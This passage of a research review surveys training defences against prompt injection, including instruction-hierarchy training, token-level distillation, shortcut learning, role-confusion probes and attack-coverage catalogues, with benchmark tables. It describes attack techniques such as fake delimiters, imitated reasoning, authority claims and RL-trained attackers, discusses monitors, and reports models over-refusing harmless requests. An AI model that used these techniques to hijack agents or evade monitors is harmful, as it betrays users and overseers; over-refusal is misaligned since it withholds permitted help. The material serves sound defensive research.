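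A language model wrote the tasks and their graders, along with responses that should pass and responses that should fail. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if its grader sorted those responses correctly, and then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. The tasks fall into four groups, or splits:

- Single-Constraint: one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, including a certain word or not mentioning competitors.
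- Multi-Constraint: between two and six of those rules at once.
- Input-Conditioned: the model has to extract something from the lower-ranked message, such as the name of a city, and output it in a strict format.
- Anti-Overrefusal: harmless requests that sound forbidden. Refusing them counts as a failure.

The last split, Anti-Overrefusal, addresses the third problem. In one task, the system prompt contains a secret PIN and the user wants a dummy PIN for testing. The attacker rewords the user's request to make it look like an attempt to get the secret PIN. The model should still supply a dummy PIN.

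Each task has an empty slot for the lower-ranked message, which an attacking model without safety guardrails fills during training. When the attacking model proposes a message, a tool inserts it into the task, runs the defending model and returns the grader's result. The attacking model then revises its message and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. Its final message becomes the training prompt. The defending model writes several responses to this prompt, and their scores are used to update its weights. The attacking model's weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because it has to beat a better defender each time. Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the defending model's other abilities.

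GPT-5-Mini-R is GPT-5-Mini trained in this way. Training raised average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the benchmarks resembled the training tasks, but others did not, such as one in which a user tries to get a tutor to reveal the answer to a maths problem.

Robustness rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conversations where the system prompt and the user conflicted, and from 0.83 to 0.95 where the developer and the user conflicted. It stayed at 0.86 where the system prompt and the developer conflicted, though a model that had fully learned the ranking should have improved there too.

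The largest gain was on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, where robustness rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The attacks in this test are designed to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. That is very different from extracting a PIN, so the gain is good evidence that the training carries over to other tasks. But the test is static, so the perfect score covers only a fixed list of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, robustness rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

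The model also became easier to steer. When Guo and colleagues added a safety policy to the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful. This fits the hierarchy, which ranks such a policy above the user's request.

Scores on science and maths questions barely changed. The model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation. The share of comparisons in which a grader preferred its response to that of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. On harmless requests in the style of IH-Challenge, its score rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00, but on similar requests from another benchmark it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The training seems to have reduced over-refusal mainly on the kind of request it included.

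Guo and colleagues then repeated the training without the Anti-Overrefusal split. The score for avoiding over-refusal, where higher is better, fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model.

In a final experiment, the researchers kept the finished model fixed and trained an attacker against it, reversing the reward so that the attacker was rewarded whenever the grader found a violation. The attacker began as a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. It rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed during training. Human attackers who could revise their attempts also succeeded on some tasks.

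Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations, kept the trained attacker's success rate lower on all three splits in the test. Against static attacks, the monitor and several other added defences had helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but GPT-5-Mini-R gained at most a little robustness from them and lost more in ability.

### On-policy distillation

The signals so far apply to a whole response, which is a problem when only part of it is right. Suppose the assistant writes, "It boils quickly but the lid sticks. Try the rival shop." The first sentence is what the customer wanted, and the second obeys the reviewer. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods cannot handle such mixed responses properly. In DPO, the response is suitable neither as y⁺ nor as y⁻. In reinforcement learning, it gets a single score, which raises or lowers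 the probability of both sentences together.

*On-policy distillation* scores each token separately. The model in training, called the student, writes a response z to the attacked prompt x. A frozen copy from before training, called the teacher, receives the clean prompt x₀, which is the same except that the injection is missing. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only supplies the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The advantage of token number t is

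Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | x₀, z₁…zₜ₋₁) − log π(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁)

If the teacher and student both give the word "sticks" in the first sentence a probability of 0.8, its advantage is zero and nothing changes. The student might give "rival" a probability of 0.5 because its input contains the injection. The teacher, whose input is only about a kettle, might give it 0.001. The advantage is then log (0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, so training strongly discourages that word but not the summary. If the student stops after the first sentence in another attempt, the teacher might give the end-of-response marker a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.2, for an advantage of +1.5.

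The average correction to the student falls to zero when the student under attack gives every token the same probability as the teacher does without the attack. This refines the rule that Wallace and colleagues called context ignorance by training the student to match the probability of each token instead of a saved answer. It has the same weakness with translation, because the student should translate a command that appears in the text, but the teacher's prompt doesn't contain that command.

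Peng and colleagues applied several methods to one model, Qwen3.6-27B, using the same 19,000 training examples for each. Most of the simulated injections were as simple as SecAlign's. The methods included Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign that still uses DPO, and reinforcement learning in which a language model judged whether each response had followed the injection.

They tested the defended models on SEP, first with fixed attacks, then with fake delimiters chosen to suit Qwen, and finally with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each model. PISmith succeeded on a test case if at least one of ten attempts worked. They also ran one fixed attack on the agent tasks in AgentDojo. Except in the last column, the figures are the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

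| Training | Fixed attacks | Fake delimiters | PISmith | AgentDojo | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign means that the earlier approach left the model hardly safer than one with no defence when the attacker was trained to beat it. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who co-wrote the SecAlign paper, supervised the study. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the data contains an instruction to add an irrelevant sentence to the answer. The Meta-SecAlign model and the model trained by reinforcement learning both explain biodiversity, as the user asked, and then add the sentence. The SecOPD model gives only the explanation. All three would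 have passed SecAlign's original criterion, which checked how a response began.

SecOPD's result against PISmith is impressive, especially since its training set contained no optimised attacks. But the experiment does not fully show that scoring each token was the reason. Both methods that let the model write its own responses during training did better than Meta-SecAlign, which used prepared pairs, so that difference may explain some of the improvement. The reinforcement learning in this experiment was also much simpler than OpenAI's. IH-Challenge has Python graders and an attacking model that adapts during training, so the 61.2% is weak evidence of how GPT-5-Mini-R would have done.

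The results on AgentDojo are also less clear. SecOPD let through 4.7% of the attacks and Meta-SecAlign 5.5%, a difference of about eight test cases out of 949. The model trained with reinforcement learning let through 0.7%, but it completed fewer of the users' tasks. The AgentDojo attack was fixed in advance, so it is still unknown whether SecOPD's resistance to a trained attacker extends to agents that use tools.

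Average usefulness also obscured some odd errors. Peng and colleagues examined 46 maths problems that the original model had solved but on which the SecOPD model's answers were marked wrong. The SecOPD model made a mathematical mistake in only four. In 20 cases it switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it stopped before finishing. The other 12 answers were correct, but the scoring program had misread them.

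SecOPD also scores the reasoning that models like Qwen can write before they answer. The teacher never reads an injection, so it never remarks on one, and as a side effect the student learns to reason as if none were there. This could make it harder for a monitor to detect attacks by reading the reasoning. The method also assumes that the application marks which parts of the prompt are trusted, and it doesn't protect against a malicious user. Peng and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection, and they expect that stronger attacks may break their model.

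### What the AI companies disclose

Outsiders can check StruQ, SecAlign and SecOPD because the researchers released their code, but they can rarely check commercial models. OpenAI had published no implementation of the instruction hierarchy, so to compare SecAlign with it, Chen and colleagues had to send attacks to GPT-4o mini, which was reportedly trained to follow the hierarchy. One hand-written attack succeeded in 1% of test cases, but the researchers couldn't run optimised attacks because they didn't have access to the model's weights.

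OpenAI states that it trains its models to follow the instruction hierarchy, and it has since published the IH-Challenge tasks and graders. But GPT-5-Mini-R is an internal model, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether any model on sale had the same training as GPT-5-Mini-R. OpenAI has also said that it trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, its own attacking model.

Anthropic has described its training in much less detail. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, it said it uses reinforcement learning, putting injections into simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. It did not disclose how many examples it used, who or what wrote them, or how it calculated the reward.

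The same post gives success rates for an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques against Claude in a web browser. Without other safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded on Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% on the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in more than their injection training, so the drop can't be credited to that training alone. Adding Anthropic's newest safeguards, which include programs that scan untrusted content for injections, cut the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

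Anthropic says in its developer documentation that it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. It still advises developers to label where the content of those results came from, and to write in the system prompt that this content must never override the user's request.

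## Whether the model learns the rule or a surface cue

A training signal depends only on the model's responses to the training examples, so the model can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer trains the shop's assistant on four examples, each with the customer's message first and a product review after it.

| Customer's request | Instruction in the review | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
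| Summarise the kettle review | To ignore the customer and recommend a rival shop | A summary |
| Say whether the toaster is noisy | To ignore the question and write a poem | An answer about noise |
| Summarise the lamp review | None | A summary |
| Say whether the rug sheds | None | An answer about shedding |

The developer wants the assistant to learn the instruction hierarchy, which here means following the customer and not the review. But at least two other rules also give the correct response in all four cases:

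- Follow the first instruction and disregard any later one.
- Disregard any instruction that contains the word "ignore" and follow all the others.

Three models could each follow a different one of these rules and still give the same probabilities to the four correct responses. Their losses under supervised fine-tuning would then be equal, so the set would not favour the hierarchy. The rule a model learns depends on which is easiest to learn from its starting point.

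Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, blame training sets in which a surface feature is much more informative than intent about whether an example is an attack. That can't happen if the labels are based on intent, because intent then predicts them perfectly. A surface feature can at most predict them equally well, as the word "ignore" does in the toy set, but the model can still learn the word instead of intent if the word is easier to learn.

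A fifth example would help distinguish these rules. Suppose the application loads a blender review into the prompt, and the customer then asks for a summary of it. The review contains an instruction to recommend a rival shop, this time without the word "ignore". A model that follows the hierarchy writes the summary. A model that follows the first instruction recommends the rival shop, and a model that only rejects instructions containing "ignore" does both. But another rule, "follow whatever sounds like a customer", fits all five examples.

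### Shortcuts in learned role separation

One way to find out what a model has learned is to move the same sentence from one role to another. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), using a GPT-3.5 model they had fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy set from Wallace and colleagues. Each system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to drop the restriction, either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt. Only the operator, who writes the system prompt, has the authority to lift the restriction.

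The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to role. The test used only 50 samples, and a system prompt that sets a restriction and then cancels it is odd enough that refusing is defensible. Still, we would expect this result if the model had learned to distrust the sentence wherever it appeared.

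Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so that it couldn't memorise any. The user's text could always be read as either data or a request. In one example, the model's task, given in the system prompt, is to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer. The user's text is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever, and the correct response is "Hypothetical".

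The test attacks targeted a system prompt that grants access only to someone with the right password. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 10% to 90% on one set and from 0% to 86% on another. It rose only from 4% to 33% on two sets from the online game TensorTrust, one containing attempts to extract the system prompt and the other containing attempts to gain access.

One attack that still worked asked the model to check the grammar of a sentence, a kind of task that the training set had always put in the system prompt. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the model's responses hardly changed, which showed that it had been identifying the trusted instruction partly by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training set raised the model's resistance to 96% against extraction and 72% against attempts to gain access.

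That removed one shortcut, but Wang and colleagues found another. When they put harmless general sentences, such as a reminder to be accurate, before the main instruction in the system prompt, the model's rate of resisting one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. To rule out an effect of the added words, they then changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token, so that the main instruction appeared further from the start. The model again became less likely to treat it as an instruction. They think the model gave special authority to the very beginning of the text and treated everything after it about equally, whether trusted or not. More varied examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect this kind of patching to go on indefinitely.

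### Position, trigger words and topic

Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral defended with StruQ and SecAlign. All their test prompts were harmless, so every rejection was a mistake.

StruQ and SecAlign both place the injected instruction after the data, so a model can easily learn to reject whatever comes last. To test for this, Li and colleagues first put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. The table gives the share of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, for which they could find no valid answer in the response.

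| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Mistral figures are the better evidence because both questions in those prompts were in the same input slot. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in a separate slot, like the one these defences use for untrusted data, so the model may have been reacting to the slot rather than the position.

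One passage in the paper's appendix suggests that the undefended models answered the questions one at a time, which would make the comparison unfair. But in a further test, both the undefended Mistral and the StruQ version received five questions per prompt. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

To test whether models react to trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks, and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. Llama wrongly flagged 8 prompts when it had no defence, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. For Mistral, the counts were 3, 17 and 0. The trigger words therefore had a modest and inconsistent effect on the fine-tuned models. The test also asked these models to classify prompts, which their fine-tuning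 had not taught them to do.

The paper's headline figure, that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, comes from external filters. One filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words. When Li and colleagues removed the trigger words, it still rejected 47.7% of them, so most of the difference came from something else in the prompts. The words mattered more for another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% when they were removed.

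The evidence for topic bias is even weaker. Li and colleagues planned to compare harmless prompts on topics that the defensive training had covered with prompts on topics it hadn't, but they didn't divide the prompts by topic. They only measured how much accuracy fell on science, maths and general knowledge questions. On Mistral with StruQ, for example, average accuracy fell from 23.3% to 12.1%. But for three of the four defended models, the reported averages match those from the two-question prompts, so these drops may just be the position effect again.

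### Failure in both directions

A model that relies on a wrong cue makes two kinds of mistake. If it rejects an instruction whenever the cue is present, then:

- share of harmless instructions rejected = P(cue | harmless)
- share of attacks that get through = P(no cue | attack)

A model that relies on the word "ignore" as its cue has no false alarms and misses no injections in the toy set. After release, its false alarm rate depends on how often customers use the word harmlessly, and its miss rate depends on how often attackers leave it out. A reviewer who politely asked the assistant to mention a rival shop, without using the word, would succeed every time.

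SecAlign models made both mistakes because they relied on an instruction's position. Mistral skipped harmless questions at the end of a prompt, and in the SEP tests described earlier, Llama was most vulnerable to injections at the start of the data. More training on the same examples could make both problems worse by strengthening this reliance on position.

### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues claim that models have learned something close to "follow whatever sounds like a customer". In their account, a model infers who wrote a piece of text mainly from its style, even when the role tag contradicts it. They call this *role confusion*, and they measured it inside the model with *role probes*:

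1. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.
2. They ran the model on each version and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes internally for each token.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the tag from the activations.

Since the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag itself. For a token t with activations hₜ, it gives a score such as

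Userness(t) = P(user tag | hₜ)

The researchers then put real user messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags and applied the probes to them. Userness was between 76% and 88% on the four open models they tested, although it would have been close to zero if the tags alone determined the score. The score for tool text never went above 20%. The score for system text fell steadily with distance from the start of the prompt, even when the researchers inserted system tags. This fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

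Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put one malicious command on web pages in 212 different framings, some of which falsely attributed it to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Another attack, which used text in the user's message to imitate the model's reasoning, succeeded in 17% to 52% of test cases on the GPT-5 models, where standard jailbreaks almost never worked. When a language model reworded the imitations in plainer language but kept the argument, average success across all the models tested fell from 61% to 10%.

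These results show that style matters a great deal, but it is harder to show that the role score reflects the cause of the attacks' success. In a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, found the same pattern on one of the models. He then tried changing the model's activations without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's direction hardly affected the attack. A push designed to change whether the model complied also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. Replacing the activations of a successful imitation with those of its reworded version cut success from 75% to 25% of 16 test cases, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much.

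Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, replied that the probe measures a by-product of the model's internal sense of role, so pushing along the probe's direction needn't change anything. In his view, the causal evidence is that Userness and attack success rose together when the framing varied and the command stayed the same. The wording of the command therefore can't explain the result, but a framing might also help an attack in some other way, such as by making the command stand out from the rest of the page.

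There is also evidence that models represent source quite well. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether text in a prompt is an instruction or data. The experiment used 60 pieces of content in six paraphrased forms, each as instruction and as data, with and without quotation marks, for 1,440 prompts per model. The hardest test reversed the link between role and quotation marks in the probe's training data. The probe still scored 0.924 and 0.918 on the two models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only the format scored 0.508.

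This doesn't directly contradict Ye and colleagues, because quotation marks are a much weaker disguise than text written to sound like the user. It does suggest that a model can have information about the source and still fail to act on it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences work by memorising attacks. That goes beyond their evidence, since they did not compare the same model before and after training on counter-examples. In a later write-up, they report that leading closed models now mostly resist imitations of their reasoning, apparently by detecting differences in style. If so, those models still rely on style, though training has taught them to use it more carefully.

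### A test for the rule

Memorising attacks can't fully explain a model's resistance to them. Wang and colleagues' first Llama model had never been trained on an attack, yet it resisted most of the attacks in two of the four sets. The models that Wallace and colleagues trained improved on held-out attacks, and GPT-5-Mini-R improved on tasks very unlike its training tasks. But the same Llama model relied on task type, so a model can generalise well to new attacks without having learned the hierarchy. It may instead have learned a broad set of cues that happens to cover most of the test attacks.

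New attacks alone won't separate these possibilities if the trusted instructions always look trustworthy and the injected ones always look suspicious. A better test would keep an instruction's wording fixed and change only its role. Let F(r, c) be the share of cases in which the model follows an instruction from role r when cue c is present. Then:

role effect = F(trusted, c) − F(untrusted, c)

The role effect should be close to 100 percentage points for every cue if the model has learned the hierarchy, and close to zero if it relies entirely on the cue. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5, where following the instruction meant not refusing, the role effect fell from 26 points in the original model (26% − 0%) to 0.6 points after fine-tuning (0.8% − 0.2%).

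The test should also reverse the cues from training, with attack-like wording in the system prompt and customer-like wording in a tool result. It also needs a control, because a model might simply prefer one of the two instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) crosses five styles of system prompt, including one that claims absolute authority, with five styles of user message. As a control, it also puts both conflicting instructions in a single user message, so any preference between them can't come from message role.

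Low scores on this test would be strong evidence that the model uses a shortcut, but high scores would be less conclusive because the test only covers the cues that somebody thought to reverse.

### If roles were unmistakable

Pant and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way instructions and data share a representation, which they say prevents a model from reliably telling where text came from. If that were the only cause, marking the source of text in a way that nobody could forge should eliminate these failures.

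The rotation that Zverev and colleagues apply to data tokens is such a mark. In their modified Llama 3.1 8B, a probe told instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, whereas conventional models needed several layers to separate them reliably. Besides the drop on the indirect injection test described earlier, average attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one test based on StruQ and from 45% to 36% on another. Against direct injections, it fell by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than three on another, and not at all on a fourth.

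The mark caused at least some of the improvement. When the researchers gave the injected tokens the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the attack success rate nearly doubled. They also trained a probe for the concept "this is an instruction". It activated on 39% of injected tokens in the conventional model and 15% in the modified one. So even with a perfect mark at the input, the modified model still represented some of the injected text as an instruction.

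An earlier method, ISE, shows that a readable mark can be nearly useless. ISE adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data tokens, and these tokens were also perfectly distinguishable at the first layer. But the distinction faded in later layers to about the level of a conventional model, and ISE did little to stop indirect attacks. charlescye thinks the hard part of this approach is probably getting models to use the information.

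Wang and colleagues tried marking roles by leaving a large gap in position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. This raised Llama's resistance to extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to attempts to gain access only from 33% to 37%. Fine-tuning the markers between roles made almost no difference. Adding examples with the roles swapped had raised the same two figures to 96% and 72%, so on this test the added examples helped more than either way of marking roles.

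Role confusion therefore seems to be part of the problem, but not all of it. Zverev and colleagues trained their models without injected instructions, and a model can do ordinary tasks well without using the mark to decide whose instructions to follow. The mark makes the right rule easier to learn, but the model probably also needs training examples that it can't answer correctly by relying on any other cue.

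## Why a finite set of attacks leaves some kinds uncovered

Adding more counter-examples doesn't necessarily add new kinds of attack. Suppose the shop's developer collects 10,000 altered kettle reviews, each with an injected sentence claiming that the customer's request is already finished. Training on them might make the assistant distrust that claim however a reviewer phrases it. But the set has no examples of a reviewer posing as the shop's manager or writing the instruction in another language.

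*Coverage* is the share of distinct attack techniques that a training or test set represents:

coverage = techniques that appear at least once in the set / all known techniques

If a catalogue lists 34 techniques, the 10,000 reviews cover 1/34 of them, or about 3%. A set of 34 reviews with a different technique in each would cover 100%, though one example of each is probably too few to learn from. The figure also depends on the catalogue, because it leaves out any technique the catalogue doesn't list.

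### What "unbounded" means

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present such a catalogue, called PIAtlas. They describe the space of possible attacks as unbounded because of the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ strings of 50 tokens, far too many for any training set. Most of those strings are gibberish, however, and the attacks that work tend to reuse a fairly small number of methods. PIAtlas sorts attacks into six classes, according to what the attacker changes:

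- the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones
- its apparent source
- how legible it is, for example by encoding or translating it
- the reason to comply
- the situation, such as a role or a fictional world
- the form of the response

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and attackers can combine them. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. The median template combined three techniques from two classes, and none used more than five classes. Damianakis and Psounis call the classes that occur together a "small, enumerable menu".

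This is less encouraging for a developer who counts techniques instead of classes. The same templates had 631 different sets of labels. There are 5,984 ways to choose three techniques from 34, and 366,145 ways to choose three sub-techniques from 131. Many of these combinations would make no sense. A model that resists two techniques separately may well resist them together, but Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model to test this.

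### A larger haul that did not protect better

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence. PISmith and a similar attack generator, RL-Hammer, each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282.

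The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen on each set of attacks and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo, whose tasks were not in the training data. They tested with three attacks: a static one that imitates chat markers, and two adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per case. The most successful of the three hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of the 40 cases, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's set in 11.

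That result came from reinforcement learning. He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, and repeated everything on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith again found more attacks. Training on the larger set of attacks gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups.

Most of the evidence comes from the first set-up, because the differences in the other three were only one or two cases. Even a gap of 19 to 11 would occur about one time in 15 if the two models were equally vulnerable. The model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks (55% compared with 61%), and an agent that often fails at the user's task may fail at the attacker's too. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that training on a larger set of attacks need not protect a model better, but weak evidence that it protects the model worse.

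He et al.'s explanation is that the generators mostly reworded a few techniques. A generator is rewarded for every successful attack, so once it finds a trick that works, it learns to use that trick more. Both generators had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each working attack diverted the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of 32 recurring strategies. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explained the attacks from the static test, which neither generator had written. If a generator kept finding relevant new strategies, this score should have risen as it accumulated more working attacks.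 On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the second of nine rounds.

PISmith's score even fell in places, which is odd because a growing set of attacks can't lose a technique it already contains. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have displaced rarer ones from the dictionary. If so, the score partly measures how common a strategy is, rather than coverage alone. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement either.

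### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's own generator earns an extra reward for attacks that the dictionary explains badly:

extra reward = s × (1 − e)

Here s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and e is the dictionary's score for that attack. A working attack gets a reward of 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and 0.8 if its score is 0.2, while a failed attack gets nothing. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps and keep the old strategies in it, so the generator can't keep getting rewarded for repeating one new strategy or returning to an old one. On the attacks from the static test, the dictionary reached a score of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

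The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful attack hijacked after training on each generator's haul.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE's set of attacks gave the best result every time, but it was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of number. Number alone seems unlikely to explain the result, since PISmith's extra attacks had not helped, but a better test would use sets of equal size.

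The full method also trains the agent to check in its reasoning whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the method scores each token by comparing its probability under a prompt to ignore the injection with its probability under a prompt to follow it.

With this training, the two adaptive searches hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 2.5% and 5% of the 40 cases. They hijacked the SecOPD version of the same model in 15% and 30%, so SecOPD only partly resisted adaptive attacks once the model was using tools. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model already trained on the instruction hierarchy, PIPETTE cut the searches' success rates from 50% and 92.5% to 5% and 10%. The trained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

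These rates come from 40 cases, which He and colleagues chose because static attacks had already worked on undefended Qwen3-4B in all of them. The rates therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general, and each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The attacks behind these rates used a small language model to write the injections, and the researchers accept that attacks with a larger budget might succeed in more cases.

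### Coverage beside the success rate

An attacker who succeeds 80 times with one technique has the same success rate as one who succeeds 80 times with 20 techniques. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) therefore want tests to also report coverage, which they define as the share of techniques for which an attacker found at least one working injection. Their attack tool works through the sub-techniques in PIAtlas and revises the attempts that fail.

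With equal compute, AUTOPI broke 42.9% of the AgentDojo scenarios, while Climbing the Hill, a generator trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1%. But AUTOPI's successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, and Climbing the Hill's covered only 21, even with extra attempts. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who looked only at success rates would choose Climbing the Hill and collect thousands of similar attacks.

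The comparison somewhat favours AUTOPI, because it builds its attacks from the same catalogue that the researchers used to score coverage. On a measure of textual variety that doesn't use the catalogue, another rival did as well or better across all the scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis also didn't train a defence on any of these attacks, so their argument that wider coverage protects a model relies on other studies.

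The most direct result Damianakis and Psounis cite comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). By their account, the paper reports adding machine-generated attacks to the training data, but these clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This probably isn't independent support for PIPETTE, because the two papers may share a first author (Damianakis and Psounis list L. He, and PIPETTE's is Lipeng He) and both methods use a dictionary of 32 strategies.

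Evidence from jailbreaks is closer to the test that PIPETTE lacked. Damianakis and Psounis report that in one study, resistance to unseen jailbreaks improved as coverage increased, with the training set kept the same size. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes a gap that training created. After early versions of the model were trained to recognise injections in tool results, they were more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. PIAtlas does not cover where an injection appears, so a training set could include all 34 of its techniques and still have this gap.

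Low coverage also makes a test too optimistic. If a model resists the most effective tested technique in 60% of scenarios, it can't do better against the most effective technique overall, and it may do worse if that technique wasn't tested. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

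### Wrong answers close to the right one

A training set can also cover too few attacker goals. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) notes that in earlier training sets the wrong response was usually nothing like the correct one. In its example, the user asks whether a forecast indicates sunny or cloudy weather, to be answered true or false, and the correct response is "True". An injection like those in the earlier sets asks for a multiplication, and the wrong response is "98".

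A model could learn to reject "98" just because it is a strange answer to a question about the weather. LocalAlign uses an injection that asks whether the forecast suggests rain, so the wrong response is "False". The model then has to distinguish two answers of the same form on the same topic. In the shop's case, the older kind of injection might produce a poem, while the closer kind might produce a summary of the kettle review that leaves out the sticking lid, which would be much more useful to a dishonest seller.

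A language model writes each of these injections in one step. According to Gong and colleagues, searching for the most effective wording would take more than 10,000 times as much computation. The wrong response must directly answer the injected command, so that training doesn't penalise changes that come from ordinary differences in the data. The model first receives Meta-SecAlign training, and LocalAlign then gives more weight to examples whose wrong response is closer to the correct one.

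On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, hand-written attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% of the time against LocalAlign. When the researchers adapted those attacks to the defence, the rates were 56.0% and 9.0%. LocalAlign also resisted GCG better, even though GCG's strange strings look nothing like LocalAlign's training examples. Training on examples chosen for their closeness to the right answer can therefore help against other kinds of attack, but the set still left gaps, since 9.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

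### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed, called the Good-Turing estimate. If a sample has n items, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

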